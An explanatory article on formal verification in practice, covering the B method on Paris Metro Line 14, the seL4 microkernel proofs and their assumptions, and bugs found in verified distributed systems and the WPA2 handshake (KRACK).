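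### When the work counted as finished

Matra, the supplier, could mostly tell whether its work was finished by counting the lemmas left to prove. Atelier B generated the complete list, and the B development was not finished until engineers had proved every one. A proof that used an added rule was sound only if the rule was, so the added rules had to be proved too. Matra then skipped the usual unit and integration tests and went straight to functional testing.

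People still had to compare the abstract model with the requirements by hand. Lecomte writes that two or three lines of technical jargon can become a full page of mathematics, and that checking whether the two match requires specialists and is very error-prone. He mentions another metro whose automatic pilot could not stop a train at a platform because of a mistake in the specification.

RATP made this comparison itself, in a separate validation that used different methods from those of the supplier, Matra. The team that Boulanger and Gallardo describe was responsible for the fixed equipment. It read the specifications critically and listed the properties that each safety function should have, including situations that must never arise, such as a train's target lying beyond another train. It then built its own model of each function, wrote tests, and ran them on the real equipment, connected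 to a simulator. The team used its model to decide whether each result was right.

Over three versions in three applications, this work produced more than 5,000 tests and 400 safety criticisms of the specifications, and revealed 110 anomalies in the safety-critical software. Matra corrected all the safety-critical anomalies before the final release.

These figures seem to conflict with the best-known claim about Line 14, that nobody found a bug in the proved software in testing or early operation. The claim comes from the developer, and Lecomte, who repeats it, applies it to the period after the proofs were completed. RATP's team worked alongside the development, so it may have found its anomalies before then. Some could also have been places where the code correctly implemented a bad specification. Boulanger and Gallardo do not say when the 110 anomalies were found or how many came from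 the specification, so it is impossible to tell how many were mistakes that a completed proof would have removed.

The claim may well be true, but it leaves out much of the work that made the software safe. Not every criticism of a specification points to an error, but 400 of them suggest that writing the specification needed at least as much attention as writing the code.

### Checking the track data

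The loop in the example assumes that block *t* + 1 lies immediately beyond block *t*. On a real line, that depends on the track layout and how the blocks are numbered. Matra kept such facts out of the code, so every section computer of the same type could run the same program with its own tables of blocks, switches and sensors. The proofs assumed that these tables had certain properties. If a table lacked one, trains might collide despite the proofs.

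An assumption about a table can be checked before any train runs, unlike an assumption about how a sensor will behave next year. RATP checked the tables on Line 14 by reversing the process that had generated them. Its tool reconstructed the original description of the track and compared it with the real one. This comparison alone exposed a great many errors. The tool also found some unanticipated track layouts that turned out to be acceptable.

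Siemens, which took over Matra's business, had to repeat the exercise on each new line. Leuschel, Falampin and colleagues describe the problem in *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB*. One assumption was that every switch has exactly one default position, chosen from a list of permitted ones. One sector had eleven switches, numbered 0 to 10, with permitted positions 0, 1 and 2. The table gave switches 3 and 7 the default position 1 and the others 0, so the assumption held.

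Most people could check that assumption by eye. Other assumptions concerned every pair of blocks on every route, or tables with more than 2,000 entries. The metro in San Juan, Puerto Rico, needed about 300 checks, and Atelier B could not complete about 80 of them. Its designers had built it for general arguments, and it ran out of memory on large tables. Checking the rest by hand took Siemens about a month of one person's time.

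ProB, a tool developed at the University of Düsseldorf, can evaluate such statements directly. Siemens sent the Düsseldorf researchers the San Juan files without telling them that they contained errors. ProB reported four false statements in the harder of two models. The researchers at first suspected a bug in ProB, but the errors were in the data and were the same ones Siemens had found by hand. The check took about 17 minutes, and later versions of ProB took less than one.

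Siemens then used ProB on projects that were still in progress, including the conversion of Paris Line 1 to driverless trains while it stayed open:

| Line | Statements checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Line 1, first component | 2,024 | 12 false; Siemens corrected the problems before delivery |
| São Paulo Line 4 | over 2,500 | Confirmed a crucial property that Siemens could not check by tool or by hand; found errors that the existing method had missed |

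The São Paulo case is more informative because ProB succeeded there where the old method had failed. But ProB was a large program that nobody had proved correct. Before relying on it routinely, Siemens wanted tests covering every part of ProB that could wrongly pass a false statement.

Checks of this kind have since become common. The later version of *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* describes projects with 100,000 items of data and 1,000 rules, where checking used to take people more than six months and now takes a computer minutes. This doesn't include writing the rules, which is again a job for people who understand railways.

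### The record since 1998

Line 14's safety-critical software was still at version 1.0 in 2009, according to Lecomte, and Bonvoisin wrote in 2016 that it had never needed modification. RATP had added one station to the line in 2003 and another in 2007, but presumably only the tables had to change. Neither source is neutral, since Lecomte's company develops Atelier B and Bonvoisin's employer, RATP, had paid for its development. However, RATP was also accountable for the line's safety, and its own staff had looked for faults.

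The original system no longer runs the line. Siemens Mobility (2024), the supplier, announced that it had replaced the 26-year-old Météor system, and RATP Group, the operator, also dates the replacement to 2024. Two days after Siemens Mobility's announcement, when Line 14 reached Orly airport in June 2024, ClearSy's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) stated that the control software first developed with B "continues to guarantee" the line's safety, but the supplier and the operator are in the best position to know. According to Siemens Mobility's *Metro line 14 in Paris*, the new system carried its first passengers on 26 February 2024, so the old one ran for a little over 25 years.

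RATP wanted a more reliable system with more capacity for a line that was doubling in length, so the replacement is not evidence of a fault in the old software. Trains now run 85 seconds apart.

Siemens's announcements about the new system do not mention B, but Essamé and Dollé (2006) wrote in *B in Large-Scale Projects* that Siemens had adopted B after Météor for all the safety-critical software in its train control systems. The new software may therefore also have been developed with B, which is perhaps what ClearSy had in mind.

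*Etude sur les évacuations des métros automatiques*, a study by the French transport-safety office STRMTG, lists Line 14 among the lines that had mass evacuations between 2016 and 2023. These could affect several thousand people at once. An invariant that forbids collisions still holds if every train on the line stops in a tunnel, and a protection system usually stops trains when it can't confirm that they are safe to move. Mass evacuations also happened on the RER A, where trains still carry staff, so driverless operation can't explain all of them.

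### B after Line 14

Siemens and its competitor Alstom kept using B and reused their models from one metro to the next. The shuttle that opened at Paris's Roissy airport in 2007 had 186,440 lines of Ada in the software for its section computers, according to ClearSy's *Development of SIL4 safety software for the fixed automatisms*. That is more than twice the figure for Line 14.

Even with automatic proof, engineers had to do some of the work by hand. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* gives figures for a typical later model of the software that protects a train. The model had about 100,000 lines of B and 23,000 proof obligations, of which 17 per cent needed interactive proof, compared with 8 per cent on Line 14. Engineers had added 3,000 rules and had to prove 15 per cent of them by hand.

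Essamé and Dollé maintained that B was nevertheless cheaper than conventional methods over the whole development process. They spoke for Siemens, which by then had years of experience and many models to reuse. A company without either would face different costs, and on Line 14 the customer had paid for much of the tooling and checking.

RATP could not keep insisting on B, because European law required fair competition for public contracts and only two signalling suppliers used the method in the early 2000s. RATP therefore asked in its tenders for B or a method equally able to prove safety. Some suppliers chose methods that generate code from a mathematical model but do not prove anything about it.

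RATP responded by learning to prove other companies' software after they had written it. In its procedure, called PERF, a translator turns the supplier's code into a formal model. RATP adds the safety requirements and environment assumptions, and a proof engine searches for a proof or a counterexample. Bonvoisin reports that every use of PERF up to 2016 revealed unsafe bugs that the validation phase had missed. He also estimates that replacing validation tests with proof reduced total validation work by roughly a quarter.

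This is still RATP's own account, but it is better evidence than Line 14 for preferring proof to testing, because the same software went through both. It also shows that a customer can get some of the benefit of proof without controlling how the supplier works.

ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues (2026), in *A History of Formal Methods in Railways*, rank B and its offshoot Event-B among the formal methods most widely used in the industry (Lecomte is one of the authors). Bonvoisin thought in 2016 that engineers had almost mastered safety-critical software but were far from mastering whole railway systems, with their many computers, operating procedures and staff. For the New York subway, engineers used Event-B to write out the argument that such a system was safe. They had tried putting everything into a single model, which grew too large while still leaving out details that the argument needed.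 They settled on a collection of separate models, each a page or two long, which people who were not experts in the method could read and question.

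## Proving hand-written code correct: the seL4 kernel

On Line 14, two translators produced the final safety-critical code from a proved model. The developers of seL4 wanted a kernel as fast as its unproved competitors, so they wrote the C by hand and then proved that it did only what its specification allowed. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues carried out the project at the Australian research centre NICTA and describe it in *seL4* (2009). To their knowledge, nobody had completed such a proof for a complete, general-purpose kernel before, although attempts went back to the 1970s.

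### What a microkernel does

A kernel runs in the processor's most privileged mode, with unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every program on the machine. A microkernel does only the few jobs that ordinary programs cannot safely do themselves. File systems, networking and device drivers run outside it.

In 2009 seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. It shares the processor among threads, which are programs or parts of programs that run independently. It also keeps programs out of each other's memory and passes messages between them. It controls access with capabilities. A capability is a reference to an object, such as a thread or a block of memory, together with rights to use it in certain ways. A program that asks the kernel to act on an object must present a capability with sufficient rights.

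The specification of such a kernel can be complete because only a few kinds of event make it run. Once the machine has started, the kernel acts only when a program makes a system call (a request to the kernel) or causes a fault, or when a device sends an interrupt. The specification describes what the kernel does in each case, including the binary format of the requests and the error codes.

In the model, a program may change any memory it has access to, in any way, and then make any request. The proof therefore covers malicious, buggy and well-behaved programs without having to describe them. The Line 14 proofs relied on facts about the track, but seL4's developers needed assumptions only about what the kernel's C code depends on, such as the compiler and the processor.

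### Three descriptions of one kernel

The proof connects three descriptions of seL4, all in the language of the proof assistant Isabelle:

| Description | Lines of Isabelle | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 | Written by hand |
| Executable specification | 13,000 | Generated from 5,700 lines of Haskell |
| C program | 15,000 | Translated from 8,700 lines of C |

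The abstract specification uses sets, lists and trees to describe what each system call does, but not how the kernel does it. Where several results would be correct, it allows all of them. The executable specification settles these choices and defines the data structures.

The developers wrote the executable version in Haskell, a programming language close enough to mathematics for a tool to translate it into Isabelle. They linked this prototype to a hardware simulator and ran real programs on it, so the operating-system engineers could try out a design before anyone tried to prove it correct. They then rewrote the prototype by hand in C, because Haskell programs need a supporting system that is much bigger than seL4 and would have been hard to verify. C also gave the engineers more control over speed.

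A mistake in translating the C could have made the proof about the wrong program, so Klein and colleagues modelled C in great detail, starting by representing memory as a plain function from addresses to bytes. A mistake in translating the Haskell would have been harmless, because nobody ships the Haskell and the proof only had to show that the C matched whatever the translator produced.

They proved two theorems:

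1. The executable specification refines the abstract specification.
2. The C program refines the executable specification.

It follows that the C program refines the abstract specification. Anyone who wants to know whether the kernel has a certain property can usually look for it in the abstract specification, which is a third of the size of the C in the same notation. (This does not work for every property. Refinement preserves statements about what is true before and after a step, but some security properties have a different form.)

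### Forward simulation

Refinement is a claim about every possible run of the kernel. Forward simulation reduces it to a claim about single steps. The developers choose a relation R, which holds between a concrete state *s* and an abstract state *σ* when the two describe the same situation. They then prove:

if R(*s*, *σ*) holds and the concrete system can step from *s* to *s*′, the abstract system can step from *σ* to some *σ*′ such that R(*s*′, *σ*′) holds

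If the two systems start in related states, the abstract system can follow the concrete one for any number of steps. The reasoning is the same as for the train door controller's invariant.

Klein and colleagues illustrate their layers with the scheduler, the part of the kernel that decides which thread runs next. In the abstract specification, the scheduler only has to choose any runnable thread or the idle thread, which does nothing. In the executable specification, it keeps a queue of threads for each priority and searches the queues from highest priority to lowest. It removes any thread it finds that is not runnable and switches to the first runnable one. If it finds none, it switches to the idle thread.

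Suppose the priority 5 queue contains thread B and then thread A, and the priority 3 queue contains thread C. B is waiting for a message, so it cannot run. The abstract scheduler may choose A, C or the idle thread. The executable scheduler finds B, removes it from the queue, and runs A. This matches a step of the abstract scheduler, because running A is one of the three permitted choices and removing B needs no counterpart in the abstract state, which has no queues.

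To prove this for every state, the developers need to know that each entry in a queue is a thread. If a queue still listed a thread whose memory the kernel had reused, the scheduler might try to run whatever that memory now held, and no abstract step would match. So the proof needs an invariant about the queues, and code elsewhere in the kernel could break that invariant.

The C code adds more detail. For example, when a thread in a queue changes priority, the C function removes it from the old queue and, if it can run, adds it to the new one. If a programmer forgot to move the thread, the queues in C would no longer match those in the executable specification, and the second theorem would fail.

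The abstract specification alone would not have caught this mistake, because it allows any runnable thread to run next. Even a scheduler that always chose the idle thread would satisfy it. The rule that higher-priority threads run first appears only in the executable specification, so anyone who depends on priorities has to read that specification.

### Designing the kernel for proof

The developers knew from the start that they would have to prove the kernel, and they designed it accordingly.

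If an interrupt can arrive between two steps of kernel code, the first step has to set up everything that any interrupt handler relies on, and every handler has to preserve everything that the second step relies on. The developers avoided most of these requirements by keeping interrupts disabled while the kernel runs, which is acceptable because almost all of its operations are short.

Destroying an object is the exception, since the cleanup can take any amount of time. At a few chosen points, the kernel checks for a waiting interrupt. If there is one, the kernel saves its progress in the last remaining capability to the object, leaves the operation, handles the interrupt, and restarts the operation. This leaves almost no interleavings to consider, as with Line 14's safety-critical software.

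The kernel leaves memory allocation to programs. It gives all free memory to the first program that runs, which shares it out. To create a thread, a program has to supply a block of memory, and the kernel checks that the new object fits inside the block and overlaps nothing else. The proof has to show that this check works. The proof does not cover how programs share out memory, so a system can still fail if they do it badly.

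**Devices.** Device drivers are ordinary programs too. The kernel contains only one, for the timer.

The programmers wrote seL4 in a restricted version of C. They could not call functions through pointers, use `goto`, let one case of a `switch` statement fall through to the next, or take the address of a local variable. The last restriction was the most serious because C programmers often use such addresses to return large results.

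These restrictions did not make the kernel slow. The usual test for a microkernel is the time it takes to pass a message from one program to another. On the same board, seL4 took 224 processor cycles, compared with 206 for a competitor's hand-tuned assembly code and 756 for the competitor's ordinary C. However, the 224 cycles came from an optimised path that was not yet part of the verified code in 2009.

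### Why the invariants took most of the work

Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants. Some are simple, such as that no two kernel objects overlap in memory, or that a reference to a thread points to a thread. Others concern how seL4 works. For example, if a capability to reply to a thread exists, that thread must be waiting for a reply.

The hardest ones support operations that remove an object or reuse its memory. If anything still refers to the old object, the kernel might later treat a program's data as, say, a thread. Searching the whole of memory for leftover references would be slow. Instead, seL4 keeps a tree that records which capabilities came from which. Before reusing a block of memory, it checks whether the capability for that block has any children in the tree, which takes a single comparison. A simplified version of the proof that this is enough goes as follows:

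1. Suppose the block's capability has no children.
2. By one invariant, any capability to an object in the block would be a descendant of the block's capability. So there are no capabilities to objects in the block.
3. By another invariant, if an object contains references to other objects, there is a capability to it somewhere. So the objects in the block contain no references.
4. By a third invariant, if *x* refers to *y*, then *y* contains a reference that leads back to *x*. The objects in the block contain no references, so nothing refers to them.

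The kernel can therefore reuse the block safely. But the developers also had to prove that every kernel operation preserves all three invariants, including operations unrelated to reusing memory. Proving invariants took 80 per cent of the effort for the first theorem, and matching up the steps took the other 20 per cent.

The second theorem took less than three person-years to prove, compared with eight for the first. The C followed the executable specification so closely that the developers did not have to prove any invariants about the C itself.

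### What the proof found

Student projects and work on a version for Intel processors had revealed 16 defects in the C code by the time its proof began in earnest. The proof revealed another 144. One involved the interrupt controller on ARM processors, which returns 0xFF when no interrupt is active. Most of the code handled this correctly, but one place checked for NULL (zero) instead. Most of the others were typing errors, misreadings of the specification, or places that a programmer had forgotten to update when the specification changed. Many could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole.

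None of the 144 was a design flaw, because the first proof had already dealt with those. That proof led to about 500 changes in the two specifications, roughly half of them related to bugs in the algorithms or design.

The figures of 16 and 144 show that code can run well enough for several projects to use it while still containing many simple mistakes. They are not a fair comparison of testing and proof, because nobody had tried to test the C exhaustively, and the proof removed the remaining bugs before further testing could find them.

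The developers could tell exactly when they were finished by checking whether any "sorry" remained in the proof. In Isabelle, a "sorry" marks a theorem that the user has assumed without a complete proof. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* records that the team eliminated the last one on 29 July 2009, and the project celebrates the date every year. Matra's count of unproved lemmas was the same kind of test.

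The specification changed during the proofs, though. The first proof led to about 300 changes to the abstract specification. The proof of the C code led to 78 more changes to the specifications, 44 to make the proof easier and 34 to show users limits that the code imposed. These changes may all have been sensible, but the people doing the proof were changing what they had to prove. Someone who accepts the work because no "sorry" remains should therefore read the final specification, which may be quite different from the one agreed at the start.

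### How much work it took

Klein and colleagues give this breakdown:

| Work | Effort |
|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4 person-months |
| Haskell prototype, including design and testing | 2 person-years |
| Setting up the translation from Haskell | 3 person-months |
| C code | 2 person-months |
| Reusable proof tools, libraries and language models | 9 person-years |
| Proof specific to seL4 | 11 person-years |

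The proof took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle, about 27 for each of the 7,500 lines of C it covered. People wrote all of it, long before AI systems could help.

Getting the abstract specification right took longer than the four months given for writing it, since that figure leaves out the 300 later changes. The time spent on those changes is presumably included in the figure for the proof.

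Other accounts put the total at 25 person-years but differ on what it includes. Klein, in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, counts every part of the verification project, including exploratory work and models that the team later discarded, and attributes about 12 of the 25 to the kernel proof itself. *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4, counts design, documentation, implementation and verification. The rows of the table add up to just under 23 person-years, so discarded work could plausibly account for the rest. For someone who already has the tools, the relevant figure for proving a kernel like this one is 11 or 12 person-years.

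The developers thought they could do it again with less effort. Their estimates for a similar kernel range from six person-years, for the proof alone, to ten. They had just learned how to do this work, so a new team would probably need longer.

Comparisons with the cost of conventional certification also need care. In 2009, Klein and colleagues cited an industry rule of thumb that certifying software to a high level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard, cost about $10,000 a line. The two later accounts give a figure of $1,000. Klein estimates that the proof cost $350 a line without the tools and $700 with everything included. The proof is still cheaper, but by a factor of about three at best, compared with nearly thirty using the earlier figure. Klein also acknowledges that certification involves more than verification and mostly concerns security, so the two costs do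 not cover quite the same work.

Later research suggests that the effort of verification grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification twice as long would take four times the work. Heiser, who helped create the kernel, cites this finding in *seL4* (2026). In theory, splitting a specification into four equal modules and proving each separately would reduce the work to a quarter. A microkernel benefits little from this because its parts depend heavily on one another. Klein expected application programs to be easier to prove for their size, since they usually divide into parts more cleanly.

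### Changing a proved kernel

Changing the kernel can invalidate the proof, and the number of changed lines is a poor guide to the cost of repairing it. Klein and colleagues report three cases from the original project:

| Change | Size | Cost of proving the kernel again |
|---|---|---|
| A system call that runs a short sequence of existing calls | One day to design and write | Less than one person-week |
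| Interrupts, ARM page tables and address spaces | Changed 12 per cent of the Haskell and added 37 per cent | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Reply capabilities | Less than 5 per cent of the code | About 1 person-year |

A reply capability lets a program answer a message once, after which the kernel deletes the capability. The kernel creates these capabilities as messages arrive. Before reply capabilities were added, the kernel created and deleted capabilities only in controlled circumstances, and the proofs relied on this. The developers now had to show that the required conditions held on many new paths through the code. Some conditions did not hold, so the developers had to change old invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel.

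In contrast, local optimisations that did not alter the kernel's visible behaviour always took little effort to verify. For anyone who commissions changes to proved software, it is more useful to ask which invariants a change affects than how much code will change.

The largest change since then has been support for mixed-criticality systems, in which safety-critical tasks share a processor with less important ones. A car might run its controls and its network driver on the same chip. The mixed-criticality version of the kernel can limit the driver to, say, 2 microseconds in every 10, so that the controls always get enough time. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the original verification, announced in June that it had proved the functional correctness of this version on RISC-V processors. The release that followed a few weeks later fixed several bugs found during the proof.

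seL4's proof that information cannot leak between groups of programs used to require a timetable, built into the kernel, that fixed the length of each group's turns for as long as the system ran. Virtual machines need longer turns while they start up than they do afterwards, so the guarantee was hard to use in practice. In 2026 Proofcraft changed the kernel to accept new timetables while running, and extended the proof to cover the change.

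### What the proof assumes

In 2009 the proof took the following as given:

- the compiler translates the C correctly
- the 600 lines of assembly code are correct
- the 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel are correct
- the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly, including the one that stores recent address translations
- the hardware works as its documentation describes

The developers have since removed the compiler from this list on some processors. Automatic tools compare the machine code that the compiler produces for seL4 with the meaning that the proof gives to the C, and prove that the two agree. Mistakes the compiler makes elsewhere do not matter, so the developers did not have to prove the whole compiler correct, which would have been a huge task because it has hundreds of thousands of lines of code. microkerneldude's *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* reports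 that RISC-V was the first 64-bit processor design for which the team achieved this.

A functionally correct kernel can still be insecure if its specification is insecure. The team went on to prove that the specification enforces integrity (a program cannot change data without authorisation) and confidentiality (it cannot learn information without authorisation). *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, 2026) dates these proofs to 2011 and 2013 for 32-bit ARM processors. Because the C code refines the specification, the results also apply to the code.

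The proof still assumes that the assembly code, the startup code and the handling of caches are correct. The seL4 developers' current list of assumptions also includes devices that write to memory without going through the processor. A faulty driver for an ordinary device cannot harm the kernel, but a driver for one of these devices could make it overwrite the kernel. The developers also acknowledge that the proof depends on human care in one place. They had to work out which conditions guarantee that memory behaves normally while the kernel runs, and nothing in Isabelle would have forced them to notice a missing condition.

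A guarantee can also be lost over time. In 2011 researchers calculated a firm upper limit on how long any seL4 operation could take. Sillitoe explains that by about 2017 nobody could reproduce the analysis, because its tool no longer had a maintainer and there was no reliable data on how long the processor's instructions took. Researchers restored the analysis in 2026 for RISC-V chips whose designs are public.

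### The record since 2009

According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, more than 15 years of testing and use have revealed no functional-correctness defects in the verified code. Over the same period, small defects turned up in every class of unverified code (the startup code and the code affected by assumptions about the compiler and the hardware), even in configurations the proofs cover.

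The foundation is describing its own product, but the code and proofs have been public since 2014, so it would have trouble hiding a failure. Heiser uses a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines. At that rate, 10,000 lines of code, about the amount verified, would ordinarily contain 10 to 30 bugs.

Comparisons with Linux are more dramatic but less informative, because a conventional kernel is about a thousand times the size of a microkernel such as seL4. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that a single run of an automated system in 2026 found 948 flaws in Linux that would let a user gain privileges they should not have. At the same rate of flaws for its size, seL4 would have about one.

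The unverified versions of seL4 make a better comparison, because they share much of the same code and development process. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) fixed a crash in an unverified multicore version. Its *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) fixed a crash that had been in an unverified version for Intel processors since version 4.0.0. This is fairly good evidence that the proof made a difference, but it isn't perfect, because multicore systems and virtual machines are also harder to program.

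The description of the other defects as "small" needs updating. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), published in July, fixed a crash that it rated critical. The bug affected every earlier version on certain 32-bit ARM configurations, including verified ones. A program could map a block of memory and then remove the page table the mapping depended on, leaving a capability with an out-of-date address. If the program then asked the kernel to clean the cache for that block, the kernel used the address and faulted, crashing the system.

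Klein and colleagues had proved that the kernel can never crash as long as their assumptions hold. They assumed that cache operations were correct, and stated in the 2009 paper that they relied on ordinary testing for them. The fault could therefore crash users' systems without making the theorem false. The risk was limited in practice because systems built with seL4's two standard toolkits do not give their components the capabilities needed to trigger the fault.

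The next release, 17.0.0, followed an audit of code that verified configurations include but the proofs do not cover. The foundation thanked the AI company Anthropic for reporting several of the issues. A list of assumptions is useful to auditors because it shows which few thousand lines they should read.

### Which kernels the proofs cover

The 2009 proof covered one type of ARM processor. According to Sillitoe's timeline, the developers extended the functional-correctness proof to 64-bit Intel processors in 2018, RISC-V in 2020 and 64-bit ARM in 2024. Proofcraft finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit ARM in August 2026. The mixed-criticality version has a functional-correctness proof only for RISC-V so far, and work on 64-bit ARM continues. A buyer who hears that seL4 is "verified" therefore needs to ask which properties the proofs cover, for which processor and with which features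 turned on.

All these proofs are for a single processor core. With several cores, kernel code can run in more than one place at once, which brings back the interleavings that the original design avoided. To avoid most of this difficulty, Proofcraft is working on running a separate copy of seL4 on each core. Programs can then use several cores, while each copy of the kernel still runs its own steps in order.

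### Timing channels

The confidentiality proof does not cover information that leaks through timing. Sison (2026) explains how such a leak happens in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*. Two programs, S and T, take turns on a processor and share a cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. S fills part of the cache with its data. T then runs, and if it uses certain parts of memory, its data pushes out some of S's. When S runs again, it times its own reads. A slow read means the data is no longer in the cache, so S can infer which part of memory T was using. T might have been handling a secret key, and S can do this without either program breaking any memory access rule.

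The remedy is called time protection. The kernel gives each program its own part of the larger cache. When it switches between programs, it resets the smaller caches they share and then waits until a fixed time has passed, so that a program can't learn anything from the length of the switch either.

Suppose program S may send information to program T through a shared page of memory, but T must not send any back. When T reads the page, it can change what is in the cache, and S can detect this by timing its own reads. The kernel must therefore also clear the cache for that page. Researchers have built time protection into versions of seL4 and tested it on real processors, but they are still working on a proof that it works.

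Timing is difficult to specify because a processor's official description deliberately omits how long each instruction takes, so that manufacturers are free to make new chips faster. The developers need new guarantees about the hardware before they can prove anything about timing.

### From the kernel to the programs

A proved kernel is not much use by itself. Heiser calls seL4 "the assembly language" of operating systems because it has no file system, no networking and no drivers apart from the timer. The proofs don't cover the programs that provide these services, but they make it possible to build a system that doesn't depend on most of its programs working correctly.

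In Klein's example, one terminal connects to either of two secret networks, and no information may pass between them. The software that handles network traffic includes a complete copy of Linux, about a million lines long, which nobody can prove correct. The system is therefore designed on the assumption that this copy will leak any information it can, and connects it to only one network at a time. When the user switches networks, a small manager program destroys the copy, wipes the network cards, and starts a fresh copy with access to the other network. The manager, about 2,000 lines of C, is the only program outside the kernel that has to be trustworthy once the system is running.

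The argument works only if the system starts with the right capabilities in the right places. If someone accidentally gives the Linux copy access to both networks, the kernel will enforce that too. For some configurations, a startup program that has been proved correct now reads a formal description of which components should have access to what and sets up the system to match. In *Verifying the seL4 Microkit*, Weibel, Kocsis and colleagues (2024) used fully automatic methods to prove the library of one of the standard toolkits correct and to verify the translation of its system descriptions into such formal descriptions.

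The programs themselves remain mostly unproved. Heiser's group is building an operating system called LionsOS on top of seL4, with most components under 500 lines. A second-year student wrote its driver for one Ethernet controller in 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver. In early trials, automatic tools could verify components of this size one at a time, because the kernel lets components affect each other only through their stated interfaces.

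## How verified systems have still failed

In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that a completely reliable, general method of guaranteeing a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility". He wrote that people can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but that a program running on a computer is a physical process, and only experience can show how a physical process will behave.

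The usual reply concedes that every proof about a program rests on assumptions. Paulson (2025) writes in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that each assumption has to be dealt with somehow, but not necessarily by proof. On this view, proof is worthwhile because people then have to trust only a list of assumptions they can inspect or test, rather than a whole program. Fetzer could accept that and still be right about what proof can guarantee. The reply's practical value depends on where verified systems go wrong.

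### Sixteen bugs in three proved systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for bugs in three research prototypes whose code came with machine-checked proofs. IronFleet and Verdi each keep copies of a service on several servers so that it keeps running if some servers crash. The copies agree on the order of requests using a published protocol, Multi-Paxos in IronFleet and Raft in Verdi. Chapar stores data and is designed to provide causal consistency, meaning that anyone who can see an effect can also see its cause.

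The researchers read the code and specifications, wrote down suspicions and tested them. They ran the systems under a tool that duplicated and reordered network packets, cut disk writes short and produced spurious errors from the operating system. When they found a bug in one system they looked for it in the other two, and they also tried bugs already known from unproved systems. This is where the 16 bugs were:

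| System | Specification | Verification tools | Code joining the proved part to the world | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Verdi | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Chapar | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 11 | 16 |

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months examining the verified systems, partly to look for mistakes in the protocols themselves, and found no such mistakes. Protocols of this kind are notoriously hard to implement. Four unproved systems they examined for comparison, including the widely used ZooKeeper and Cassandra, had 12 confirmed protocol bugs in one year of reports, at least one in each. The core of Raft has a TLA+ specification, but programmers still introduce bugs when they implement the protocol, as Antithesis' *finding bugs in raft implementations* describes.

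Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, because the unproved systems had far more features and users. Still, only 12 of the 555 bugs sampled from the unproved systems, about 2 per cent, were in protocols, so proving a protocol would have left most of them in place. Another 390 were in storage on individual machines and in system management tools, which none of the three proofs would have covered.

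### Specifications that left something out

Networks sometimes deliver the same packet twice, and a client that gets no answer will send its request again. If the server executes both copies of a request to add one to a counter, the count will be one too high. IronFleet's code discarded duplicates, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the protection by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification.

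IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug because, as they understood it, the guarantee they were aiming for did not include discarding duplicates. They added a comment to the code saying so. A user who understood the guarantee differently could have relied on a protection that a later programmer was free to remove.

The way to catch this sort of gap is to break the program on purpose and see whether the proof fails. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables random pieces of code and runs the verifier again. Depending on the function, it needed an average of 18 to 8,015 attempts to find a change that removed the protection and still passed verification. Someone who receives a program with its proof can do the same by hand for the functions that matter most.

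Chapar's specification bug was simpler. In a test program, one user uploads a photo and then posts the word "Uploaded", and anyone who can see the post should be able to see the photo. The program first checked that the post said "Uploaded" and then asserted that the post was not empty, which is always true at that point. It should have asserted that the photo was not empty.

#### KRACK

The best-known omission of this kind affected practically every Wi-Fi device. When a phone joins a network protected by WPA2, the standard security protocol of the time, it exchanges four messages with the router to confirm that both know the password and to agree on a fresh encryption key. Cryptographers had separately proved that this key stays secret and that the encryption method is secure. Vanhoef (2017) notes in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that nobody had published an attack other than password guessing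 in over a decade.

The phone installs the key when it receives the third message. It then encrypts each packet using the key and a packet number, which must never repeat under the same key. If the router does not receive the fourth message, it resends the third. The phone then installs the same key again and restarts its packet numbering.

An attacker within radio range can cause this by blocking the fourth message. Suppose the phone encrypts two packets, *p* and *q*, under the same key and number. The encryption combines each of them with the same stream of bits, *k*, so the attacker records

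*c* = *p* ⊕ *k* and *d* = *q* ⊕ *k*

where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Combining the two recordings cancels *k* and leaves *c* ⊕ *d* = *p* ⊕ *q*. If the attacker can guess what *p* contained, which is often easy, *q* follows at once. Android 6.0 did even worse. It had erased the key from memory after the first installation, as a remark in the standard suggested, so the second time it installed a key made entirely of zeros.

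The attack did not contradict the proofs, because the attacker never learns the negotiated key and each side does confirm the other's identity. But the model of the handshake did not include the moment the phone installs the key, and nobody had proved that the handshake and the encryption were secure together. The fault was in the standard, so a programmer who followed it would probably have produced a vulnerable device.

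Vanhoef found the problem while rereading some OpenBSD code and wondering what would happen if the function that installs the key ran twice. A model checker could have checked for the same problem, given the invariant that no device encrypts two packets with the same key and packet number. The model would have needed to include resent messages and drop the usual simplification that encryption is perfect. Researchers later built such a model, reproduced the attacks with it, and proved that certain repairs prevent them.

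### Assumptions that did not hold

All 11 bugs in the code around the proofs came from a mismatch between what the proofs assumed about the rest of the system and what it provided. Five involved communication, three involved the disk, and three involved limits on resources such as memory. Nine of the 11 could make a server crash or hang.

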